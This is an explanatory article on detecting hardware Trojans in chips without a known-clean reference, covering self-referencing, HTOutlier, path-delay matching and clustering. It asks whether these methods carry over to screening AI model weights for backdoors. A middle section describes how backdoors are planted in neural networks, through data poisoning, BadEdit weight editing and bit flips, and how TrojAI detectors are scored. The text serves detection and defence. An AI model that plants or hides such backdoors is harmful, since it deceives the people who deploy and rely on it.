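# Hardware Trojan detection without a golden reference, and whether its methods can find tampered weights in AI models

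## What are hardware Trojans, model backdoors and golden references?

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to an integrated circuit, usually one that lies dormant until a rare condition occurs. Engineers can screen chips for such changes even without a chip they know to be clean. AI models can carry a comparable flaw in their weights, the stored numbers that determine how a model behaves. Can similar methods be used to screen the weights without a clean copy of the model?

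### Who can alter a chip

Most companies that design chips no longer make them. They send a layout file, which specifies the shape of every transistor and wire, to a foundry, a separate company that owns the factory. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues explain in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) that an attacker could be someone who intercepts the file in transit, someone who breaks into the foundry's storage, or a single employee with access to the files. Any of them could swap one small logic circuit for another from the same library, and the normal production line would then build the altered version without anyone else at the foundry having to take part.

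Tampering can also start earlier. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar, in *A Survey of Hardware Trojan Taxonomy and Detection*, trust the commercial software that designers use but not the ready-made circuit blocks they buy. Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, in *MERO*, distrust the software as well. Comparing a chip with its design cannot reveal a Trojan that was already in the design. Dorschel and colleagues assume a clean design and look only for later tampering.

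The change can be small. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar describe a processor that researchers altered by adding less than 1% to its logic. One of the attacks it supported let an intruder log in without a password and with full administrator rights.

### Trigger, payload and the limits of testing

A Trojan typically has a trigger, which is the condition that sets it off, and a payload, which is the change it then makes to the circuit's behaviour. Chakraborty and colleagues use "payload" more narrowly, for the point in the circuit whose value the Trojan alters. Some triggers need several internal signals to take particular values at the same moment. Others depend on a count. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' examples, a small counter advances each time two signals take a certain pair of values, and the circuit malfunctions only when the count reaches a set number. Jain, Zhou and Guin (2021)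 add a class of analog Trojans to these digital ones.

In *Self-Referencing* (2010), Du, Narasimhan and colleagues simulated a four-bit arithmetic unit with separate blocks for adding, subtracting, multiplying and shifting. An instruction code selects which block to use. They put a Trojan occupying 2.7% of the unit's area into the subtractor. Its trigger was two input bits being equal, and its payload inverted one bit of the answer. Some subtractions would therefore be wrong, while additions and multiplications would still be correct.

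That trigger is far too common for a real attack, since two random bits agree half the time and a tester who tried a handful of subtractions would notice. A serious attacker would pick a rarer one, such as a trigger that needs four independent signals to each take a value that occurs once in a hundred inputs, which happens on average once in a hundred million inputs.

Engineers derive ordinary factory tests from the netlist of the intended circuit, which lists its gates and the connections between them. The tests therefore look for defects in the intended gates, not for Trojans. Engineers also cannot write a test for every possible Trojan. Chakraborty and colleagues calculated that a benchmark circuit of only 451 gates could contain about 10<sup>11</sup> different Trojans, even counting only those with at most four trigger signals and a single payload. To detect a Trojan, a test must both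 trigger it and carry the resulting wrong value to an output where the tester can see it.

In their simulations of eight benchmark circuits, test patterns designed to find manufacturing defects exposed on average 58% of sampled Trojans with two trigger signals, but only 13% of those with four. These Trojans were fairly easy to expose, because a signal counted as rare if it took its less common value up to one time in five.

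### Side channels and process variation

The other approach is to measure the chip instead of checking its outputs. A side channel is a physical quantity that leaks information about a circuit's activity, such as the current it draws, the time a signal takes to cross it, or its electromagnetic emission. A Trojan's extra gates draw current when their inputs switch, so measurements can reveal the Trojan even while its payload is idle. In Du and colleagues' simulation, the tampered unit drew visibly more current than the clean one when the subtractor was operating.

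Unfortunately two clean chips do not draw the same current either. Process variation is the name for the harmless physical differences that manufacturing produces, both between chips and between regions of one chip. Much of it comes down to the threshold voltage, the voltage at which a transistor switches on. Du and colleagues approximate the switching current of a gate as

I = k(V<sub>DD</sub> − V<sub>T</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

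where V<sub>DD</sub> is the supply voltage, V<sub>T</sub> the threshold voltage and k a constant for the process and the type of gate. Take a supply of 1.0 volt and a threshold of 0.30 volts, figures chosen only for illustration. If the threshold comes out 20% low, at 0.24 volts, the current rises by about 18%. If it comes out 20% high, the current falls by about 16%. A Trojan of a few gates in a processor of a hundred thousand transistors adds far less than that.

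Repeating the measurement averages out instrument noise but not process variation, which is a property of the chip and is present every time. However, part of this variation is shared between neighbouring regions of a chip, which tend to deviate in the same direction. Du and colleagues use this for self-referencing, which means judging one part of an object by another part of the same object.

### Why a golden chip is hard to come by

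The obvious remedy is to compare the suspect chip with a golden reference, a chip known to be untampered. The first side-channel method for finding Trojans, which Tehranipoor and Koushanfar attribute to Agrawal and colleagues, worked this way. The tester applies random inputs to several chips and records the power they consume, then takes a few of them apart to confirm that they are clean. The power readings from those few chips become the standard for judging the rest.

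Everything depends on taking the chip apart, which is slow and destroys it. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that this takes months for a single chip. More recent work is faster. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues milled and etched away the silicon from the back of four chips and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. Imaging an area of one or two square millimetres took between 23 and 53 hours per chip, and the software took a few more hours to compare the images with the design.

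Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a test in which one team altered the design files after the foundry had made the chips, so that the chips and files differed in 40 places. A second team searched for the changes without knowing what or where they were, and found 37. The three it missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, nominally 28 nanometres. The software also flagged 517 unaltered cells (small standard blocks of logic) out of about 3.4 million.

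Dorschel and colleagues later reanalyzed the same images with a better comparison method and found all the planted changes. But they also found pairs of cells with opposite functions that look identical or nearly identical in these images, and they used such cells to design a processor Trojan that this kind of inspection would miss. More sensitive microscopy might distinguish some of the pairs, at considerable cost. So even a chip that someone has dissected and approved as a golden reference could contain a Trojan that the microscope didn't reveal.

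A larger problem is that dissecting some chips doesn't prove the others are clean. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes an attack in which a foundry uses a separate mask (the stencil that prints the circuit onto silicon) to put the Trojan into only part of a batch. If one chip in a hundred has the Trojan and the buyer destroys ten random chips to inspect them, the chance that all ten are clean is 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90%.

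Researchers are therefore interested in golden-free methods, which work without a golden chip. Many of these methods still trust something else, such as a design file, a simulation or a set of examples. The microscope inspection is golden-free in this sense, since it compares a chip with its design and not with another chip. Researchers have been slower to develop side-channel methods that work without a clean chip. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) notes that most electromagnetic techniques still need golden data or labelled examples, although a buyer at the end of a modern supply chain may have no trusted baseline.

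### Weights and backdoors

A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, is a calculation in layers of simple units called neurons (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017, *Neural Trojans*). A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds the products, and usually applies a fixed function to the sum before passing on the result. With inputs of 3 and 2 and weights of 0.5 and −0.25, the sum is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The last layer gives the answer, which for a classifier is the input's category, or class.

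A program sets the weights automatically through training. It compares the network's outputs with the correct answers for a large set of examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this until the weights stop changing much. A small network may have a few thousand weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, describes models with up to nine billion.

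A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a network that a particular trigger sets off. Much of the literature, including TrojAI, also calls this a Trojan. Liu and colleagues imagine a company that buys a face-recognition network for its entrance. The seller has trained the network to recognise the employees, but also to mistake a spy's face for an employee's. The spy's face is the trigger, and that employee's identity is the target class, the output a backdoored classifier gives in response to the trigger. The buyer tests the network on photographs of people who should get in and has no reason to try the spy's, so the network passes. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the trigger worked more than 99% of the time, while the network still classified about 98% of legitimate inputs correctly.

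An attacker can put a backdoor into the weights in two ways. The first is to add training examples that pair the trigger with the target class, so the model learns to associate them. Reese and colleagues cite one attack that succeeded by poisoning 1% of the data, and others that needed only 0.005%.

The second route is to change the model's stored values directly rather than its training data. Reese and colleagues describe an attack called BadEdit, which computes new values for selected weights of a language model from just 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. In many tests, the attack succeeded nearly every time the trigger appeared, and it barely reduced the model's ordinary performance.

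The smallest change of this second kind is a bit flip, which changes one stored binary digit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Its effect can be large. In a common eight-bit format, the number 5 is 00000101, and flipping the first digit turns it into −123. An attacker may do this to a copy of the model already in a computer's memory, for instance by disturbing the memory electrically. This is not usually called poisoning, a term that NIST (2025), the US standards institute, limits to attacks during training.

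The buyer of a network is in much the same position as the buyer of a chip. Liu and colleagues note that there is no golden "chip" to compare with, because a customer who could build the clean network would not be buying one. They add that a network, unlike a chip, is approximate and expected to make some mistakes, so a wrong answer is not in itself evidence of malice. TrojAI's organisers found that detectors repeatedly mistook badly trained models for backdoored ones. One response is static weight inspection, which looks for statistical oddities in the stored weights without running the network on any input.

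### Error rates and AUC

A detector for chips or models usually gives each item a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an item is flagged as tampered. Suppose a detector scores five clean models at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 70, and four tampered ones at 35, 60, 80 and 90. With a threshold of 50, it flags one of the five clean models, so the false positive rate (the share of clean items flagged as tampered) is 20%. It misses one of the four tampered models, so the false negative rate (the share of tampered items passed as clean) is 25%.

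Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more tampered models. At 75, the detector flags no clean models but misses half the tampered ones. At 32, it catches every tampered model but also flags two in five clean ones. Du and colleagues face the same tradeoff with supply current. A limit close to the golden value rejects clean chips whose current varies normally, while a looser limit misses small Trojans.

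AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a detector separates tampered items from clean ones without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen tampered item scores above a randomly chosen clean one. The five clean and four tampered models above form 5 × 4 = 20 pairs. The tampered model at 35 scores above three of the clean ones, the one at 60 above four, and those at 80 and 90 above all five. The tampered model therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.85. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would get 1.0.

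TrojAI first scored detectors by how close their stated probabilities came to the truth, with heavy penalties for confident mistakes. The research teams then spent much of their time adjusting the probabilities, and some clipped them to avoid the worst penalties. TrojAI later switched to AUC, which measures only how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones. AUC is useful for comparing detectors over many models, but a buyer with a single model to judge still has to choose a threshold.

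## Can parts of one chip serve as references for each other?

Instead of a golden chip, several groups have used the suspect chip itself as the reference.

### Comparing regions by their current

Du and colleagues first divide the chip into regions. In a processor, these can be functional blocks such as the adder, or the stages that each instruction passes through. If a design has no clear blocks, software can divide it where the fewest wires cross. A region should be small enough that a Trojan would draw a noticeable share of its current, but large enough that random differences between transistors average out. In their simulations, 50 switching gates were enough to average out these differences.

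The tester then needs inputs that cause a lot of activity in one region and little in the others. A program generates random inputs, simulates how much activity each causes in each region, and keeps those that concentrate activity in the intended region. It then picks a set of these that drives every rarely used internal signal to its rare value several times, since an attacker would probably connect a Trojan to such signals.

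With region i active, the tester measures the current I<sub>i</sub>, and then computes a relative difference for every pair of regions:

S<sub>ij</sub> = (I<sub>i</sub> − I<sub>j</sub>) / I<sub>i</sub>

This table uses invented currents to illustrate the formula. A threshold voltage 20% too low raises all currents by 18%, as in the earlier example.

| Chip | Adder | Subtractor | S |
|---|---|---|---|
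| Clean, typical thresholds | 100 | 80 | 0.20 |
| Clean, all thresholds 20% low | 118 | 94.4 | 0.20 |
| Trojan in subtractor, typical thresholds | 100 | 84 | 0.16 |
| Trojan in subtractor, all thresholds 20% low | 118 | 99.1 | 0.16 |
| Clean, all thresholds 20% low, subtractor 1% higher still | 118 | 95.3 | 0.19 |

A subtractor current of 84 is unremarkable by itself, since clean chips with thresholds up to 20% off range from about 67 to 94. The relative difference between two regions' currents is much more informative. A region's current is roughly the number of switching gates, n, times the current of one gate. A shift common to the whole chip multiplies every region's current by the same factor, which cancels in the relative difference and leaves S<sub>ij</sub> = (n<sub>i</sub> − n<sub>j</sub>) / n<sub>i</sub>. This value depends only on the design. A Trojan adds current to only one region,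 so it changes the relative difference.

This stops working in the last row because a shift that affects only one region doesn't cancel. A Trojan that added 1% to the subtractor's current would look identical. *Intra-Die-Variation-Aware Side Channel Analysis for Hardware Trojan Detection* limits such shifts by comparing the power of neighbouring regions only.

The tester arranges the S values in a matrix, subtracts the matrix of a typical clean chip, and sums the squared differences. If the total exceeds a set limit, the tester marks the chip as tampered. For the two regions in the table, the total is 0.0051 for the chip with the Trojan and typical thresholds, and 0.0002 for the clean chip in the last row. The rows and columns that deviate most show which region to suspect, and the tester can divide that region further and repeat the procedure.

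However, Du and colleagues take both the typical matrix and the threshold from several chips known to be clean, or from extensive simulation. Their method makes process variation much less of a problem, but it still needs clean chips unless the tester is willing to trust the simulation.

The method was tested on a simulated 32-bit arithmetic unit and a simulated digital filter, each with a Trojan smaller than 0.01% of the circuit's area. Threshold voltages varied by up to 20%. The method detected 94.1% of tampered arithmetic units and 93.4% of tampered filters, with false positive rates of 0.9% and 2.28%.

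These are very small Trojans. In a circuit of a hundred thousand transistors, 0.01% would be ten transistors, or two or three simple gates. But the simulated conditions also made detection easier. Du and colleagues list variation between chips and random variation between transistors, but not regional variation, which doesn't cancel out, and they don't mention instrument noise.

Their test on real hardware used a larger Trojan, at 0.08% of the area. They loaded a processor design onto ten FPGAs, which are chips whose logic the user configures after manufacture, and added the Trojan to two of them. Both stood out clearly, and the measurements correctly located the Trojan in the subtractor. They used the other eight chips to set the limits for a clean chip, then took the two clean chips for the final test from those same eight. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how often the method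 would flag a clean chip that was not used to set the limits.

### Predicting each measurement from the others

A region comparison uses two measurements at a time, while Zhang, Yu and Xu use many in *HTOutlier* (2012). They record the chip's current under a range of input patterns and call each reading a signature. Only some patterns will cause activity in the Trojan, so their signatures should stand out from the rest.

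The signatures first have to be made comparable. Simulating the netlist shows how many gates switch under each pattern and where they are on the chip. Dividing each current by the number of switching gates gives roughly the average current per switching gate. Two signatures will be closely correlated if they involve many of the same gates, or gates in regions that tend to vary together.

For each signature, the program then selects the k others that should correlate with it most, and predicts it as a weighted sum of these neighbours:

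predicted S = λ<sub>1</sub>S<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>S<sub>2</sub> + … + λ<sub>k</sub>S<sub>k</sub>, where λ<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub> + … + λ<sub>k</sub> = 1

Suppose three neighbours read 1.00, 1.02 and 0.98, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The prediction is 1.002. If process variation made the whole chip draw more and raised every reading by 0.1, the prediction would also rise by exactly 0.1, because the weights sum to one. The chip-wide shift therefore cancels when the prediction is compared with the actual reading, as it does in Du and colleagues' ratio.

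The program picks the weights that minimize the expected error. Statisticians call this technique ordinary kriging and use it for spatial data. The result can't be worse on average than copying the single best neighbour, since the program could give that neighbour all the weight. The same calculation shows how much a clean signature is likely to differ from its prediction, which gives a confidence interval. If the interval in the example runs from 0.98 to 1.02 and the measured value is 1.05, the signature is a suspected outlier.

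A signature affected by a Trojan can also distort the predictions for its neighbours. Suppose A is affected and B is clean, but B's prediction depends heavily on A. Both may then fall outside their intervals. The program sets aside every suspect and repeats the check on the remaining signatures until it finds no more. It then returns the suspects one at a time. Everything still fits when B is returned, so B was a false outlier. A is a true outlier because returning it puts a signature outside its interval again. The program classifies the chip as infected if it finds even one true outlier.

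The tester doesn't need a golden chip, but still relies on a Trojan-free netlist from the designer and a statistical model of process variation. The foundry can provide that model, but it is also where the Trojan is assumed to have been added. Zhang and colleagues allow for an inaccurate model by assuming 5% more variation between chips, 3% more variation between regions, and 3% weaker correlations than the model states. Those margins would cover honest errors, but might not cover a model falsified to hide a Trojan.

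### Two very different results for the same method

Zhang and colleagues compared HTOutlier with self-referencing and with direct comparison between chips. They simulated seven standard benchmark circuits, with Trojans that made up 0.2% of the gates, 10% process variation and 1% measurement error. HTOutlier detected between 98.8% and 99.9% of tampered chips, depending on the circuit. Self-referencing detected about 20%, and direct comparison about 5%.

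The last figure may be no better than chance. The researchers compared the methods at equal false positive rates, using limits set at a 95% confidence level for clean signatures. They don't report the resulting false positive rate for whole chips, but if it was near 5%, direct comparison flagged tampered chips about as often as clean ones.

The figure for self-referencing is harder to explain, because Du and colleagues reported catching about 94% of Trojans that were less than a twentieth of this size. Differences in test conditions explain some of the gap, since Zhang and colleagues included measurement error and a model of variation with regional shifts. They also don't explain how they divided their circuits into regions for the comparison. Du and colleagues had chosen an arithmetic unit whose blocks are easy to activate separately, and self-referencing may do much worse on circuits that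 lack such blocks. In each paper the researchers' own method did best, and HTOutlier's results are all from simulation.

The two methods differed less on larger Trojans. On one of the larger circuits, self-referencing caught roughly 80% to 90% of Trojans that made up 0.5% of the gates. HTOutlier caught nearly 100% of those that made up more than 0.2%, and its results hardly changed as process variation rose from 5% to 20%.

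Measurement error affected HTOutlier much more. With errors of 2% to 4%, it still caught most Trojans of 0.4% or 0.5%, but fewer than 20% of those at 0.1%. With an error of 5%, it caught only about 60% of Trojans even at 0.5%.

Averaging repeated readings reduces random measurement error by the square root of the number of readings, so 16 readings bring an error of 4% down to 1%. If a very small Trojan adds 0.01% to the measured current, reducing a 1% error to that size takes 10,000 readings. Averaging also doesn't remove any error that is the same in every reading. Activating one region at a time helps, because the Trojan then accounts for a larger share of the current than of the chip's area. Even so, Du and colleagues' figure of 0.01% is best read as what self-referencing can do under nearly ideal conditions.

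### Comparing matching paths

Delay can replace current as the side channel. In *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection*, Vaikuntapu, Sahula and Bhargava (2022) look for two paths in the same chip that use the same types of gate. One includes a wire that rarely changes value, where an attacker might well put a Trojan, and the other serves as its reference. Both paths are slower in a slow chip, so if the two delays are plotted against each other, with one point per chip, the points fall close to a straight line. An extra gate on the suspect path moves that chip's point off the line.

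This works while the Trojan is dormant, because the signal has to pass through the payload gate whether or not the trigger has occurred. Testers therefore don't have to guess which inputs might activate the Trojan. In simulations of benchmark circuits, the method caught all the Trojans with a false positive rate below 3%. The simulations included threshold voltage variations of up to 20% between chips and 15% within a chip.

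Matching the paths takes care because a gate may take longer to switch one way than the other. If the two paths contain the same gates in a different order, a gate may switch up in one path while its counterpart switches down in the other. In one example, this reduced the correlation between the paths' delays to about 98%. Averaging each path's delays for a rising and a falling signal restored it to 99.997%.

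The tester again needs a trusted netlist to find the pairs. If a wire has no suitable partner path, the designer has to add gates to create one before manufacture. The method also can't find a Trojan that doesn't affect delay.

### Comparing a chip with itself at another time

Even two matching paths are made of different transistors. *Golden-Free Hardware Trojan Detection with High Sensitivity Under Process Noise* (Hoque, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) avoids this problem by comparing a circuit with itself at two different times.

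The tester puts the chip into a chosen state, applies a sequence of inputs and records the current in each clock cycle. The tester then uses other inputs to return the chip to the starting state and repeats the sequence. A clean chip makes the same transitions in the same transistors both times, so process variation does not affect the comparison. The current should be identical except for measurement noise.

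A Trojan with its own memory may behave differently. If it contains a counter, for example, its count has probably changed between the two runs, so different gates switch and the current changes. But the chip's reset signal might also reset the counter. If every run then began with a reset and took five clock cycles to reach the starting state, the counter would have the same value each time and this comparison would miss the Trojan. Hoque and colleagues therefore use routes of different lengths to the starting state, ideally lengths with no common factor.

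They simulated three circuits of roughly 20,000 gates each, with three kinds of Trojan: a counter, a small circuit that steps through a series of states when rare events occur, and a 20-bit shift register that leaks a secret key. They also measured the noise of a real test board and added similar noise to the simulations. The table gives the difference between the two runs in microamps.

| Circuit | No Trojan | Counter | Rare-event circuit | Shift register |
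|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic unit | 2.68 | 47.26 | 214.30 | 89.88 |
| Encryption circuit | 3.11 | 87.09 | 215.30 | 78.28 |
| Processor | 2.96 | 4.10 | 33.90 | 33.63 |

Most of the Trojans are easy to separate from the clean circuits. The exception is the counter Trojan in the processor, at 4.10 microamps against 2.96 for the clean version. A slightly noisier test board could hide that difference.

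For the arithmetic unit, process variation was 1.6 milliamps before correction. Adjusting each chip's current for its overall process shift reduced this to 84 microamps, low enough to detect counters of more than 14 bits. Comparing two runs left only 2.76 microamps of measurement noise, which made counters of more than two bits detectable. Hoque and colleagues argue that ordinary tests would catch smaller counters because they would trigger within four clock cycles. This holds if the counter advances on every cycle, but a two-bit counter that advances only on a rare event could stay dormant for much longer.

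They also measured three FPGAs, one of which contained a Trojan, an 8-bit counter. The current varied from run to run by microamps in the two clean chips and by milliamps in the tampered one. The result is clear, but it covers only one Trojan in one chip.

The tester doesn't need a golden chip even to set the threshold, since they can measure the noise while holding the suspect chip in a constant state. The method would also work if every chip in the batch had the same Trojan. Hoque and colleagues present this as an advantage over HTOutlier, which they say needs some chips to be clean. But HTOutlier, by Zhang and colleagues, compares signatures within a single chip, so tampering with every chip in the batch shouldn't prevent it from working either.

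The method has several other requirements:

- The Trojan must have its own memory. A Trojan that responds only to the current values of its input signals behaves the same in both runs, and Hoque and colleagues leave these to ordinary logic tests.
- The design must be trustworthy, and the tester must know enough about its states to find routes back to the starting point.
- The tester must use the chip's normal operating mode. An attacker could easily find the signal that puts a chip into test mode and use it to switch the Trojan off.
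- The Trojan must actually change state between runs. One that waits for an exact sequence of inputs, and starts again after any wrong one, will nearly always be in its initial state.

For this last kind, Hoque and colleagues propose designing the chip with a hidden feature that freezes its own memory, so that any remaining changes must come from the Trojan. They also consider a Trojan that follows the original circuit's states so closely that both runs look alike. They argue that such a Trojan would have to be nearly a copy of the circuit, which would make it large enough for other methods to detect.

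### Judging a chip without its design

All these methods need some knowledge of the design. In *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026), Tahghigh and Salmani tried to do without it by looking for irregularities in the electromagnetic emissions of a single device. They recorded the emissions many times under different inputs, reduced each recording to one number, and tested whether the numbers formed one group or two. They treated the larger group as normal. A second group suggests that a Trojan was active in some of the recordings.

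The method sorted recordings from a clean encryption circuit on an FPGA into one group, and recordings from each of four versions with different Trojans into two. However, the Trojans were active unusually often. The researchers expect a real one to appear in perhaps 2% to 5% of recordings, but they classify a chip as suspicious only if at least 20% of its recordings look abnormal. One test Trojan was active in about 11% of encryptions, and the method caught it only because it mistakenly put 21% of the recordings in the abnormal group.

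Trojans that are always active need another approach because there are no normal recordings to compare with. *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) analyses the chip's emissions using time windows of different lengths and counts the statistical clusters needed to describe each result. In a clean circuit, the count should change with window length because different windows pick out different phases of the work, whereas a constantly active Trojan should keep the count steady. In the paper's test, the typical count for mid-length windows was about three with a key-leaking Trojan, lower than for the clean circuit.

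Two months later, in *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection*, the same researchers tested a Trojan based on the same benchmark. Its count was again steady, but at the opposite extreme, close to the maximum of ten. A second Trojan, a free-running oscillator, gave a count that fell as the windows grew longer, much as the clean circuit's had in the earlier paper. Neither paper sets a numerical threshold for calling a circuit tampered, and in both the researchers could compare against a clean version of the circuit, which a buyer with one unknown chip wouldn't have.

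## Can simulation or clustering stand in for a clean chip?

Self-referencing and HTOutlier both compare a chip's readings with other readings from the same chip. The readings can also be compared with a simulation of clean chips or with the rest of the batch.

### Simulating the clean chips

A tester with a few golden chips can measure several side channels on each one and plot it as a point, with one axis per measurement. The tester then draws a boundary around the points, and any chip that later falls outside this trusted region is suspect.

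Liu, Huang and Makris (2014), in *Hardware Trojan detection through golden chip-free statistical side-channel fingerprinting*, draw the region without golden chips. They start from a trusted simulation of the circuit, which can produce any number of simulated clean chips with random process variation. But the simulation relies on a description of the manufacturing process, and the transistors on a real wafer (the disc of silicon that a foundry cuts into chips) may all be faster or slower than that description predicts. To correct for this, they use process-control monitors, which are simple test structures that foundries normally include either on each chip or in the strips between chips where the saw will cut. Measurements from these structures show how the process turned out, and therefore what a clean chip from that wafer should look like.

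The last component is a statistical model of the distribution's tails, or extreme ends. The boundary of the trusted region lies there, and even a large simulation produces few points that far out. If the boundary should exclude one clean chip in 1,000, 2,000 simulated chips provide only about two examples beyond it. A tail model estimates the boundary from the shape of the rest of the distribution.

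The test used a fabricated wireless chip that encrypts data with a 128-bit key and transmits the result. Antonopoulos, Kapatsori and Makris describe the chip's two Trojans in *Security and Trust in the Analog/Mixed-Signal/RF Domain*. Both leak one bit of the key with each bit transmitted, the first by slightly raising the signal's power and the second by slightly raising its frequency. An attacker with an antenna and an oscilloscope could recover the whole key from one 128-bit block.

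The group measured 40 clean chips and 40 with each Trojan. Even at the strongest of 15 settings, the tampered chips' transmission power stayed within three standard deviations of the clean average, so a simple power limit would have missed them all. The researchers then compared the power of six transmitted blocks together, using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of measurements that vary most across the data. In the resulting plot, the clean chips and the two tampered versions formed clearly separate groups. *Hardware Trojans in Wireless Cryptographic ICs*, a dissertation on these methods, attributes this to the close correlations between signals in a radio circuit, which a modification is likely to disturb even if each signal looks normal by itself.

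Liu, Huang and Makris report that the region they drew without golden chips was almost as effective as one learned from golden chips. However, these Trojans are unusually easy to detect because they must alter the transmission in a regular way for the attacker to read the key. A small digital Trojan waiting for a rare trigger makes no such regular change. The foundry also makes the monitors, so they are harder to trust if the foundry is the suspect.

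### Correcting a timing simulation

*LASCA* (Vakil, Behnia and colleagues, 2020) also argues that this approach's power measurements miss Trojans of only a few gates, and that its monitors are too few and too simple to show how different gates and wiring layers behave. *LASCA* instead measures delay and uses the chip's own signal paths as monitors.

A Trojan's trigger adds a small load to each wire it monitors, which makes the wire switch more slowly, and the payload adds at least one gate to the path it alters. Designers have software that predicts the delay of every path, and a tester can measure the real delay by raising the clock speed until the path fails. A Trojan would in principle show up as a difference between the two, but they differ even without one, because the software makes pessimistic assumptions about the supply voltage and foundries keep improving a process after publishing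 the model that the software uses. These differences can mask the delay a Trojan adds.

LASCA trains a small neural network to predict the difference between the software's figure and the measured one. The network's input is 48 features of a path, such as how many gates of each strength it has and how much wire it uses in each metal layer. The training data come from the suspect chips, but a Trojan touches only a few paths out of thousands, so the network learns the correction that applies to paths in general. When Vakil and colleagues included 20 or 40 affected paths in the training data, the results hardly changed.

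The tester first sorts the chips into fast, normal and slow groups and trains a network for each. The tester then averages each path's delay over many chips in the same group. Averaging over 100 chips reduces random variation tenfold, as it does with repeated readings. The paper's formula gives a hundredfold reduction, which is too high. A path is suspect if its average delay differs from the corrected prediction by more than four standard deviations of the network's usual error.

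In the fast group, that threshold was between 27 and 39 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), depending on the circuit. A simple two-input gate adds 45 picoseconds, enough to exceed it, and LASCA found between 80% and 89% of payloads across three benchmark circuits, with 360 payloads inserted in each. It found fewer of the triggers because the extra load on a watched wire often delays the signal by less than the threshold, although a Trojan with several triggers gives the tester several chances to detect it.

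The false positive rate was between 0.11% and 0.39% per path. A clean design with 4,000 tested paths would therefore produce between 4 and 16 false alarms, so the method yields a list of places to investigate. Vakil and colleagues tested it only in simulation, and imitated a change in the manufacturing process by making the simulated transistors about 5% faster or slower. A real process may drift less evenly.

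Vakil and colleagues average across chips, assuming that every chip contains the Trojan. If only half do, a 45-picosecond gate shifts the average by 22.5 picoseconds, which is below the threshold for all three circuits. The average would reach the threshold only if the Trojan was in at least 61% of the chips for one circuit, and 86% for another.

### Sorting a batch into groups

Clustering software groups items by similarity, without labels showing which are clean. In *A Novel Golden-Chip-Free Clustering Technique Using Backscattering Side Channel* (2020), Nguyen, Yilmaz and colleagues use it to choose which chips in a batch to dissect.

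They direct a steady 3 GHz radio signal at the chip and record the reflection as their side channel. A transistor reflects the signal slightly differently when on than when off, so the chip's switching leaves a pattern in the reflection. A dormant Trojan's trigger circuit still checks for the condition that would activate the Trojan, and that activity changes the pattern.

The analysis then goes through several steps:

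1. Measure the strength of the reflection at the first 40 harmonics, or multiples, of the chip's clock frequency.
2. Divide each harmonic by the one before. Moving the probe further away weakens all of them, and the ratios cancel this out.
3. Reduce the 39 ratios to the 10 or 12 combinations that hold nearly all the information.
4. Sort the chips into six clusters, deliberately more than the expected number of designs.
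5. Link clusters whose centres are close together. Clusters connected by a chain of links count as one group.

If more than one group remains, the batch probably contains more than one design. The buyer dissects one chip from each group to find out which design is clean.

Nguyen and colleagues loaded clean or tampered designs at random onto 100 FPGA boards. They tested nine Trojans in three circuits: an encryption core, a small processor and a serial port. All the Trojans stayed dormant, and their sizes ranged from 1.8% to 3.3% of the original circuit. The method separated clean boards from tampered ones without error. In one test, the boards lay about 5 or 6 units from the centre of their own group and 22 or 23 from the centre of the other.

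The researchers then shrank one Trojan's trigger to 0.19% of the circuit, leaving the payload unchanged, and again made no errors, though the groups moved closer together as the trigger shrank. The method failed to separate boards with the 0.19% trigger from boards with a 0.39% version, although the two triggers differ by about the size of the smaller one. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the method detects a Trojan by activity of a kind that the clean circuit lacks, and that a Trojan whose activity resembles the original circuit's would be harder to find.

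This test used 100 boards, so it covers process variation much better than most. But every batch mixed clean and tampered boards. The method links clusters at a distance based on the batch's own average spacing, so it might also split an entirely clean batch, and the experiments don't show how often. The buyer would then dissect one extra chip. The experiments also didn't include batches with only one or two tampered chips, and missing those chips would matter more.

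Ghimire, Alkurdi and colleagues, in *A Golden-Free Unsupervised ML-Assisted Security Approach for Detection of IC Hardware Trojans*, tried clustering on 32 purpose-built chips. Each chip had eight ring oscillators as sensors, which are loops of gates that switch back and forth continuously and slow down when nearby circuits draw current. The researchers took 25 sets of readings per chip, 23 with a Trojan and two without. The best clustering method was 93% accurate.

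That figure is less impressive than it looks, because 23 of every 25 sets of readings came from Trojans, and a detector that called everything tampered would be 92% accurate. The error rates are better evidence that the method does separate tampered readings from clean ones. In its best configuration, it passed about 7% of tampered readings as clean and flagged about 4% of clean ones, with an AUC of 0.96.

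However, it produced four clusters, and Ghimire and colleagues used the true labels to identify the clean one. A tester without labels might have assumed that the largest cluster was clean, which would have been wrong here. Nguyen and colleagues propose dissecting a chip from each cluster, which is one way to solve this problem. Another is to use labelled examples, as Senevirathne, Vishwakarma and Rezaei (2026) do in *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations*. They train a network on power readings from clean hardware, then set its threshold using readings labelled clean or tampered. In a test that used added noise to imitate a Trojan, their detector still became unreliable when the disturbance was below 3% of peak power.

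### Sorting one chip's recordings

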